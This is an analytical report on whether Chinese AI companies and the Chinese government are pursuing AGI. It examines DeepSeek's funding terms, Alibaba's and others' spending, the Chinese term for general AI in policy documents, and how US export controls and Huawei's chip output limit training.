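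He also rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, saying that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, has to make money. He said the government wouldn't give him "a single cent". That was too strong, since a state fund invested in DeepSeek shortly afterwards, though it presumably expects a return on its stake.

In the same meeting, Liang said DeepSeek would turn fully to commercial work only in the distant future. He described selling access to models as a by-product of the research, and as the fallback if the research fails. A sceptic could reasonably quote his other answers as evidence that DeepSeek is an ordinary business with an unusually patient founder, but these statements count against that reading.

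### DeepSeek's funding

DeepSeek's first outside funding round is better evidence than anything Liang said, because its terms affect what he can do later. The round closed in June 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to a translated article published by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, Liang put in 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital each put in 3 billion, and the state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund put in 1 billion. The round valued DeepSeek at about 367.5 billion yuan ($54.3 billion) before the new money.

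Most of these investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages instead of buying DeepSeek shares directly, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* explained. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the state fund invested in the company itself and kept its voting rights.

If Liang turns down a profitable product in 2028, Tencent and CATL won't be able to overrule him, because they will have no votes. They also can't cash out before 2031, so they have less reason to press for quick profits. You would expect these terms from a founder who wants to spend years on research that may not make money.

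One would also expect this sort of deal from any founder who wants control and has many willing investors. In April, the reported figures were a raise of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, so demand had clearly grown very fast. Liang may have given up little to get these terms.

His own investment of 20 billion yuan, about $3 billion, is more impressive. It was nearly a fifth of his fortune, which Bloomberg had previously estimated at $16.7 billion. He did receive a larger stake in DeepSeek in return, and Bloomberg now estimates his fortune at $36 billion, but plenty of other people were willing to invest the money instead.

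The round reversed Liang's years-long refusal of outside capital, under pressure from ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. In the transcript, Liang says the deal will help DeepSeek buy chips, which he describes as its main shortage, and keep its staff. He says that DeepSeek's only core interest is a stable team, that it will certainly reach AGI if nobody leaves, and that the share options employees received with this round have greatly reduced the risk of departures. Both uses fit an attempt at AGI, but they would be just as helpful to a company that only wanted to sell better models.

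A second round began within weeks. DeepSeek wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money, and it had started to prepare for a stock-market listing. After the transcript went viral, DeepSeek told some prospective investors in late July that they would not be signing in the coming days, although it might resume the deal later, Fan and Li reported. ChinaTalk wrote that Liang had also pushed back the listing. He had been willing to delay at least $1.5 billion in funding, partly because he was angry about a leak. This is better evidence that he values control than that he wants to build AGI, but he doesn't seem to have been short of cash or in a rush to sell shares.

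### Alibaba

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, sees AGI as only a starting point towards his final goal of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass people and improve itself. In a speech at the company's Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, he described AGI as a system with people's general cognitive abilities and said it was certain to arrive.

Wu described three stages. AI first learned from people by training on what they had written. In the current stage it assists people by using tools and carrying out tasks. In the last stage it will surpass them, once it can gather raw data from the physical world and learn from it without people preparing it first. This combines the third and fourth steps on Liang's staircase. Wu didn't say when ASI would arrive.

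In the speech, Wu also said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan it had promised in February 2025 to invest in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That sum is more than Alibaba had spent on them in the previous decade, and more than seven times DeepSeek's whole funding round. Wu said that by 2032 Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

Alibaba's accounts show that about 22 billion yuan more cash went out than came in from July to September 2025, after an inflow a year earlier. The company attributed this to spending on cloud infrastructure and on its expansion in instant delivery, where it was competing to bring people meals and groceries within the hour. The delivery spending suggests that ASI was not Alibaba's only priority.

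Data centres are also a sensible investment for Alibaba even if ASI never comes, because it can rent them to customers. In the same speech, Wu predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide, and he obviously meant Alibaba to be one. ASI would need enormous amounts of computing, which Alibaba sells. So the spending shows that Wu expects very large demand for AI, but it's weaker evidence that he would keep investing if that demand disappeared.

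### Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is more cautious about dates. In the autumn of 2025 he told reporters that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably remain far behind them in many others. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, sounds closer to Liang. When the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, he told staff that it would return fully to research on its foundation models, with aims including continual learning and self-improvement. Two days later Zhipu co-hosted the AGI-Next summit with Tsinghua University.

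Zhipu's finances fit this. Its prospectus shows that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, seven times its revenue of 312 million, and set aside roughly 70% of the money from its listing for research on general-purpose models. Most of Zhipu's spending went on research, whereas start-ups that lose several times their revenue while competing for market share tend to spend the money on advertising and discounts.

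The main evidence that Zhipu isn't trying to build AGI is that about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own systems. This work requires a lot of attention to each customer, and it isn't obvious that it brings AGI any closer. Zhipu may do it because it has no rich parent company to pay for research.

Moonshot has given up more products. In 2024 it dropped two overseas apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for making music videos. After R1 appeared, it sharply cut advertising for its Kimi chatbot and concentrated on its models. In a letter to staff at the end of 2025, its founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote that Moonshot should overtake Anthropic and become the world's leading AGI company. He also said the company had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to go public.

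Yang's target is to beat a rival, which is easier to measure than AGI but doesn't tell us much about what he thinks AGI is. The patience didn't last, if the reported plan to go public in early 2027 is right. The advertising cuts may not have been much of a sacrifice either, since Kimi was competing with ByteDance's Doubao and a free DeepSeek chatbot, and would probably have lost. Kimi K3 is better evidence that the company is trying to build AGI, because few companies would train such a large model if their main aim was a cheap chatbot.

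It is less clear whether MiniMax is trying to build AGI. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025 that AGI would certainly arrive and should serve ordinary people. The company's adjusted loss in 2025 was about three times its revenue, and it continues to train large models such as M4. But its prospectus shows that about two-thirds of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from companion apps, in which people talk to invented characters, and from its Hailuo video generator.

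Liang refuses to make products like these, and Moonshot abandoned its own. Yan could answer that they pay for the research, and that MiniMax has no hedge fund backing it. He could also dispute Liang's view that video is a distraction, since a model has to learn something about the physical world to predict what happens next in a film. So far, MiniMax hasn't had to choose between AGI and its apps.

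### ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu

ByteDance says less about AGI than the start-ups do, but it spends far more. In January 2025 it set up Seed Edge, a programme for long-term AGI research with its own computing resources and less frequent performance reviews. The less frequent reviews are a good sign, because large companies often end speculative research by asking for results every quarter. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, about half of it on AI processors.

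ByteDance can afford to run Doubao, Seedance and Seed Edge at the same time, so its spending, though large in absolute terms, doesn't show which of them it would keep if it had to choose.

Tencent's leaders have been openly relaxed about being first. In 2023 its founder, Pony Ma, compared AI to electricity and said that in the long run it wouldn't matter much who brought out the light bulb a month earlier. Yao Shunyu, its best-known researcher, thinks AI has entered a "second half". According to TMTPost's *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent’s AI Second Half*, his view is that researchers spent years mainly looking for methods, such as one system for translation and another for Go. He thinks the important task now is finding the right problems to solve. This suits Tencent, which can look for them in WeChat and its large games business. Its clearest bet on AGI may be the 10 billion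 yuan it invested in DeepSeek, which gave it no vote in the company.

Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. A few weeks later he told an audience in Shanghai that a basic model is worthless without applications. He may have changed his mind since.

In early 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent heavily on Lunar New Year giveaways to attract people to their chatbots. Alibaba announced 3 billion yuan, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million. A year earlier DeepSeek had gained its users without paying to attract them, and it decided not to try to attract more.

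### Is the AGI talk just advertising?

Sceptics can point out that companies benefit from talking about AGI whether or not they mean it. Such talk justifies valuations that current sales cannot, which matters to companies that want to go public, and it attracts researchers who could earn a good salary anywhere. Liang himself told investors that the AGI vision holds his staff together and gives DeepSeek an advantage over companies that only want to serve customers. In 2024 he told Yu that the best people come for the hardest problems.

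The case also rests on a Brookings finding, by Kyle Chan, that AGI is a less prominent idea among Chinese developers than among American ones. Liang and Wu, the industry's two most quotable executives, are among the exceptions, so it would be a mistake to judge the industry by them.

Chan is probably right about the industry as a whole. Tencent, Baidu and much of Alibaba's business fit his description well. But the exceptions still matter, because a small number of companies train most of China's strongest models. Three of the four leaders in the summer of 2026 (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu) put model research well ahead of their other products.

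The argument about recruitment is also weaker than it first appears, because researchers who join DeepSeek to build AGI can leave if it stops trying. Liang says that losing them is the only thing that could stop him. Whether he started talking about AGI because he believed in it or because it helped with hiring, he now has to keep doing the research.

The companies' actions are a better guide to which ones are trying to build AGI than their statements are. DeepSeek has turned away users, passed up opportunities to build products and denied investors voting rights. Moonshot has closed apps, and Zhipu has spent several times its revenue on research. None of this proves that the three companies would keep going if customers stopped paying for better models, because that hasn't happened yet. Alibaba and ByteDance have spent the most, but on things that would probably pay off even without AGI.

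| Company | Stated goal | Costly evidence for it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI, through continual learning and then AI that improves AI; no date in 2026 | Refused video and a push for consumer users; Liang invested 20 billion yuan; most investors have no votes and a five-year lock-up | Main source is an unconfirmed pitch to investors; now raising money and preparing a listing; selling model access is the fallback |
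| Alibaba | ASI, with AGI as the starting point; no date | 380 billion yuan over three years; negative cash flow in late 2025 | Data centres earn money without ASI; also spent heavily on instant delivery |
| Zhipu | AGI; AI still behind people in many respects in 2030 | Research spending seven times revenue in 2024; about 70% of listing proceeds for model research | Most revenue from installing models for individual customers |
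| Moonshot | To become the world's leading AGI company | Dropped two apps and cut advertising; trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model | The advertising may have been a losing battle; now reportedly planning to list |
| MiniMax | AGI that serves ordinary people | Loss about three times revenue while training large models | About two-thirds of revenue from companion and video apps |
| ByteDance | Long-term AGI research through Seed Edge | Separate computing resources and slower reviews for that research; 160 billion yuan of planned capital spending | Rich enough to avoid choosing; also leads in chatbots and video |
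| Tencent | Useful AI in its own products | 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, without a vote | Its founder saw no need to hurry |
| Baidu | Applications; in 2024 its founder put AGI more than ten years away | Little | Its founder called models worthless without applications |

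## Does the Chinese government want AGI?

The Chinese government wants AI used across the economy, and it pays for some research into general AI. But its main policy documents contain no budget or deadline for AGI, and their numerical targets for AI measure adoption. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing wants AGI, partly because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

### One term with two meanings

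The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) combines *tongyong*, which means "general" or "general-purpose", with *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence". Some writers use it to mean AGI. Others mean the general-purpose AI that China already has, such as chatbots that can translate, write code and answer questions, as opposed to programs that only recognise faces.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, took up the term in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. The official summary of that month's meeting, known as a readout, was the first to promote general AI, as Heide noted in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. In one sentence, it told officials to attach importance to general AI, build an innovation ecosystem for it and guard against the risks. The meeting was about the economy, and the technology passage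 translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* also covers industrial self-reliance and electric vehicles. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI, and English-language readers could easily take the sentence that way.

Official newspapers explained the term in different ways. Economic Daily, a state paper that communicates the Party's economic policy, defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which sounds fairly close to AGI. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in People's Daily only contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a written debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic cited the People's Daily article, and the Believer replied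 with another from the same paper, published in February 2025. Its author, Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". Since both sides can quote People's Daily, the newspaper doesn't settle what the leaders meant.

Translators disagree too. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has a clause about exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated this as "artificial general intelligence". Euclera's English version of the plan has "general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, preferred "general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Xinhua is the state's own news agency, so its choice deserves some weight, but the translator may just have picked the most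 familiar English phrase.

### What the documents promise

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued the most detailed document, the "AI Plus" opinions, in August 2025. The council told ministries and provinces to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include cars, phones, household appliances and wearables, so China could meet both targets without getting any closer to AGI.

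The opinions don't define the penetration rate, and later official figures show how much the definition matters. In Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December, the state planning agency put AI's penetration of key industries above 80%. The same week, an industry ministry official said that just over 30% of large manufacturers used AI, according to Anadolu's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026). Both figures can be true if the planning agency counts an industry once some of its companies use AI, but neither measures the rate for which the State Council set a target.

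The State Council's opinions never mention AGI, but their clauses on basic theory, new model architectures, AI chips and very large computing clusters would suit an AGI effort. The State Council also wants more "patient capital" for AI and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. It set no amounts or dates for any of this.

The national legislature approved the five-year plan in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the government's 2017 AI plan used the same Chinese term in a clause about mathematical models and theory. The new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. The clause on general AI ends a sentence encouraging work on multimodal AI, agents and robots. One commenter in a discussion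 on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, thought that anyone who gave AGI half a sentence in 140 pages probably didn't understand what it meant.

Costigan wrote that this clause was as close as the plan came to mentioning AGI. But in a box on frontier science, the government also promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This commitment is firmer than exploring pathways, though it is part of the neuroscience programme, which also includes treatments for brain diseases.

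The planners used stronger language for other technologies. They promised "unconventional measures" to win breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but didn't include AI models in that list. They also committed to building 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G, but promised only feasibility studies for very large AI clusters. The government's annual work report, presented the same month, didn't mention AGI. Costigan concluded that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term aim, worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for an annual one.

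| Document | Uses the Chinese term? | Main commitment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Yes | Attach importance to general AI and guard against its risks | None |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | Yes | Pool computing power, supply data and fund research on large models | None for general AI itself |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | No | Spread AI through six fields | Over 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
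| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Yes | Explore paths to general AI and study very large clusters | None for general AI |

Local governments have been more willing to put general AI in the names of their programmes. In 2020 Beijing's city government backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, which is clearly AGI in the strong sense. The city's 2023 measures were more practical. Officials planned to subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to give the city's model developers priority access. They also wanted research on reasoning, alternatives to today's models and keeping AI in line with human intentions.

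Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and held a competition that drew more than 300 teams, offering subsidies to winners that moved there. Inner Mongolia also held a competition. In April 2025 Shanghai listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI. Some of these programmes probably have more to do with attracting companies than with AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that the detailed provisions of the local policies emphasise health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

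### Diffusion alone, or diffusion and the frontier

Many analysts think that Beijing wants diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use, and has no AGI project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see current methods as promising but probably inadequate. They wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of anything like the Manhattan Project. Their argument relied on the AI Plus initiative and a 2024 Party resolution on economic reform. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly interpreted the new five-year plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

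ChinaTalk's Skeptic also cited a remark by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science commission, that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismissed this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that things could change.

These arguments are good evidence that Beijing isn't racing, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want AGI. A government that expects AGI to take 20 years could want it very much and still spend most of its money on factories. The Skeptic also joked that AI Plus meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI", but a few months later the State Council published clauses on model architectures and very large clusters, which make that claim hard to defend.

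The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that the Party pursues frontier research and diffusion together. On this view, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China control over the most powerful systems. The essay relies on the 2017 plan, Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter the uncharted parts of AI, and his remark to the Politburo in April 2025 that China should seize the opportunity and win the advantage. It also quotes the AI Plus opinions at length.

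The Jamestown Foundation is right that the Party wants more than applications, but some of its evidence is weak. The "AGI-linked targets" it says the State Council wrote into national policy in August 2025 are for smart devices and agents, and the document doesn't mention AGI. Jamestown says Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used", but the same could be said of almost any speech about ambitious AI research. It describes his April 2025 remarks as giving equal weight to the frontier and deployment, but according to the official headline, translated in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". It also treats Eddie Wu's prediction of superintelligence as a sign of what the Party thinks, although Wu was promoting Alibaba's cloud business.

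The foundation also expected more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability in the short run. The five-year plan came out within months, but its AI chapters set no numerical targets for either.

A September 2026 article in The Wire China took a different view from Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. It argued that analyses of Beijing's focus on economic growth had misled people into thinking Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier, and that they were therefore shocked by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This is a fair criticism of anyone who judged Moonshot by State Council documents, but it would be the same mistake to infer the government's aims from Moonshot's models.

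### What the state pays for

Government spending is better evidence than slogans, though much of it would make sense whether or not AGI was the goal. In January 2025 Bank of China, a state-owned bank, announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compared this $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The bank's support includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment, and must also cover robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. State banks also tend to avoid risky research. The Believer replied that the bank's chairman had named computing centres as a priority, so a good part of the money might go to them.

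Direct state investment in the companies that talk most about AGI is small. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, about 2% of the total.

A state-led AGI programme, by contrast, would need a few enormous clusters under one management, first claim on the country's best chips, and leading researchers working on the same design. Judging by American companies, it would also cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Amazon alone made capital investments of $77.8 billion in 2024. The Chinese industry ministry once made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside other priorities such as the metaverse. But the projects were meant to produce data centres with 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

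The Skeptic cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. But the chips were scattered among small data centres, many of them underused. Under the five-year plan, a national network will send work to data centres with spare capacity, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees as a way to get more out of scarce hardware. This should help companies serve more customers, but it helps much less with training a frontier model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place.

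Published documents can't rule out a secret programme, but such a programme would have to take many chips from companies that already say they have too few.

The best argument against the sceptics is that a government that wanted AGI but lacked advanced chips would sensibly start by learning to make them, and Beijing has concentrated its effort there. The third round of its semiconductor fund raised $47 billion, and chips come first on the list for "unconventional measures". The Skeptic answered that economic or military aims could justify the same spending. Both explanations fit, so the chip programme is weak evidence about whether the government wants AGI. Beijing's actions once it has enough chips will be better evidence, particularly whether it builds the very large clusters it is now only studying.

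Meetings with founders are even weaker evidence. Within weeks of R1's release, Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. His meeting with Li was reportedly about that year's government work report. The report went on to promise wider use of large models and more AI phones and computers, but it did not mention AGI. At the meeting with Xi, the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The Skeptic also recalled that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, received similar attention from a premier in 2013, and that the government later targeted Alibaba in its crackdown on technology companies.

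### Xi's July 2026 speech and the statements since

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies reports in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that he asked near the start how people should get along with "thinking machines". He also spoke of "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. State media emphasized other parts of the speech, with Chen and Gu (2026) quoting him in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* on guiding AI with human wisdom and international consensus.

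A leader who worries about losing control of thinking machines presumably believes that very capable ones are possible. ChinaTalk's Believer had already made a similar argument, that nobody fears extreme risks from AI without believing in transformative AI. The worry shows that Xi takes the possibility seriously, but not that he wants to build such a system. Arcesati is also unsure that Xi shares Western researchers' concerns. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had interpreted human control broadly, to include people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

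Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gave a more political explanation. Lu said that while Chinese models were far behind, officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem. Now that the models are closer to the frontier, China needs to address other countries' worries if it wants to lead on AI governance. None of the five specialists in the DigiChina forum reported any promise by Xi to build AGI.

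In October the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on advanced technology, promising breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, more computing power, and full implementation of AI Plus, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. They also said they would use the "new nationwide system", their name for state-led mobilisation, to speed up landmark products. A crash programme for AGI would probably start with language like this. But in the same guidelines they warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new technologies and threatened to hold them responsible for big losses from blind investment. That threat gives local officials a reason to hesitate before financing a giant computing cluster that might never pay for itself.

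In December, the planning agency named mining, work at height and disaster response as its priorities for AI Plus, and the industry ministry promised support for chips, basic algorithms and early research on brain-inspired AI and world models. According to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, the national data agency has also helped 106 industry consortia build high-quality datasets. A company pursuing AGI could use some of that data, but the programme is organised around the needs of particular industries.

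### How policy reaches the companies

Beijing mostly influences AI companies by changing what is profitable. In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale wrote that the state doesn't tell companies which models to build or which chips to use. Instead, the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because public-sector customers more or less expected it.

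The AI Plus initiative creates customers in a similar way. The government has set up more than 30 national pilot bases where companies can test AI in real workplaces. It also promises to select 1,000 enterprises as examples for others in its manufacturing plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. A developer that wants this business needs a reliable, affordable model that works on Chinese chips. It doesn't need the most capable model, so these rewards push companies towards building models behind the frontier.

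The main restrictions apply to releasing models to the public. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence. After Xi's speech, Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may offer. These rules can delay a product, but they don't stop a lab from training a more capable model for its own researchers.

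USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, noted in April that China's leaders had put much less pressure on companies over training methods than over the use of domestic hardware. The five-year plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects. A company can therefore pursue AGI without official instructions if it can pay for the work.

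Some companies have gone well beyond what government policy requires. No national document sets superintelligence as a goal, as Eddie Wu has for Alibaba, or requires a start-up to train a model as large as Kimi K3. The government praises open-source AI, yet Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. The industry ministry also wants early work on world models, which Liang considers unimportant at this stage.

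## How much do chips and money limit Chinese companies?

A shortage of chips holds back every Chinese company that wants to train models as large as those of the American leaders. The start-ups are also short of money. That is a much smaller problem for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and some of the richest companies put applications first anyway. Limits on chips and money therefore explain the choices of DeepSeek and Moonshot well, but explain those of Tencent and Baidu poorly.

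### How the export controls work

The US government requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the list of restricted chips several times. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded to the first rules by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H800 and later the H20, but the government then restricted those as well.

Other controls aim to stop China from making equivalent chips. The US and its allies limit sales of the machines that print advanced chips. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, this has left SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, stuck at a process known as 7 nanometres. Nvidia's suppliers use newer processes that fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Since December 2024 the US has also restricted high-bandwidth memory, without which an AI chip spends much of its time waiting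 for data.

About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its own Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the three months to July 2025, according to Nvidia results cited in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

Washington later relaxed its rule for the H200, which is considerably stronger than the H20. But Beijing restricted imports, presumably to protect demand for Chinese chips, and in July 2026 a US official called shipments "minimal". The Chinese government was therefore partly responsible for the shortage in 2026.

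### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei makes the most capable Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips that are far more powerful. In Epoch's estimate, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei will therefore add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. CFR had earlier also estimated 4% for 2026, even though it generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

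Huawei rates its newest chip, the Ascend 950, at 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP8, a number format common in AI training. That is about half the speed of an H100. Huawei compensates by wiring very large numbers of chips together, and plans to sell systems of 8,192. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in this area, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well chips at opposite ends of such a system communicate.

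Memory is the main bottleneck in production, so Huawei has split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR uses slower memory and is meant for reading a customer's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. The 950DT uses the scarce high-bandwidth memory and is better at writing the answer. Epoch estimates that little of Huawei's output in 2026 relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

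| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese makers can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled before the controls, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rule, and Epoch expects them to use it up in 2026. Much of the silicon in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips was foreign too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* counted 2.9 million pieces from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's recent growth is therefore a poor guide to what China can make alone. Epoch calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its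 output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Several other Chinese companies make AI chips. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. These chips are useful for experiments and for serving customers, but their software and connections differ from Huawei's, so a developer can't easily combine them with Huawei chips in one big training run. The companies also compete with Huawei for Chinese memory.

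### Can Chinese chips train a large model?

Huawei's early record was bad. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch reports that the company went back to Nvidia after engineers sent by Huawei couldn't complete a training run. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis also blamed Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model.

Meituan has since had more success. The company says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) checks whether this was possible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a standard rule of thumb for training compute, gives about 10²⁵ operations. The chips were probably similar to Huawei's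 older 910B, and 50,000 of those could do the work in roughly 33 days.

So Meituan's account is plausible, although it hasn't published how long the run took or how much time it lost to breakdowns. LongCat is also well below the frontier. In independent tests, it scores close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

Cunningham then estimated what it would take to train a model the size of Kimi K3. A cluster of 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs could finish the main training run in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 depending on how smoothly it went. The same number of Nvidia GB300s might take five days. The main run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, so the developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips for much of a year.

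Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. One Kimi K3-sized project would need between a sixth and a third of that supply, so China could support a few such projects but not ten. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described the first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI cards, which its maker exhibited in Shanghai in July. Such clusters will help whoever gets to use them, but they don't increase how many chips Chinese factories can make.

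In the unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang complains that too many Chinese companies are building foundation models. In Momentum Works' version, he says the US has perhaps three such companies and can concentrate its resources, while China divides its own among many more. Part of each Chinese company's shortage therefore comes from having so many domestic rivals. Liang expects three or four companies to remain in the end.

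### Nvidia chips by other routes

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for their most important work. One legal way to use the best ones has been to rent them in data centres outside China, since the older controls mainly covered where chips were shipped, not who used them remotely. Moonshot gets much of its compute this way, so the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres threatens it more than it threatens companies that own their machines.

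Some companies also appear to buy chips that the controls forbid. ChinaTalk reports that, in the same leaked record, Liang said the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He reportedly said DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese chip industry. The remark is unconfirmed, and "noncompliant" could refer to American rules, Chinese rules or both.

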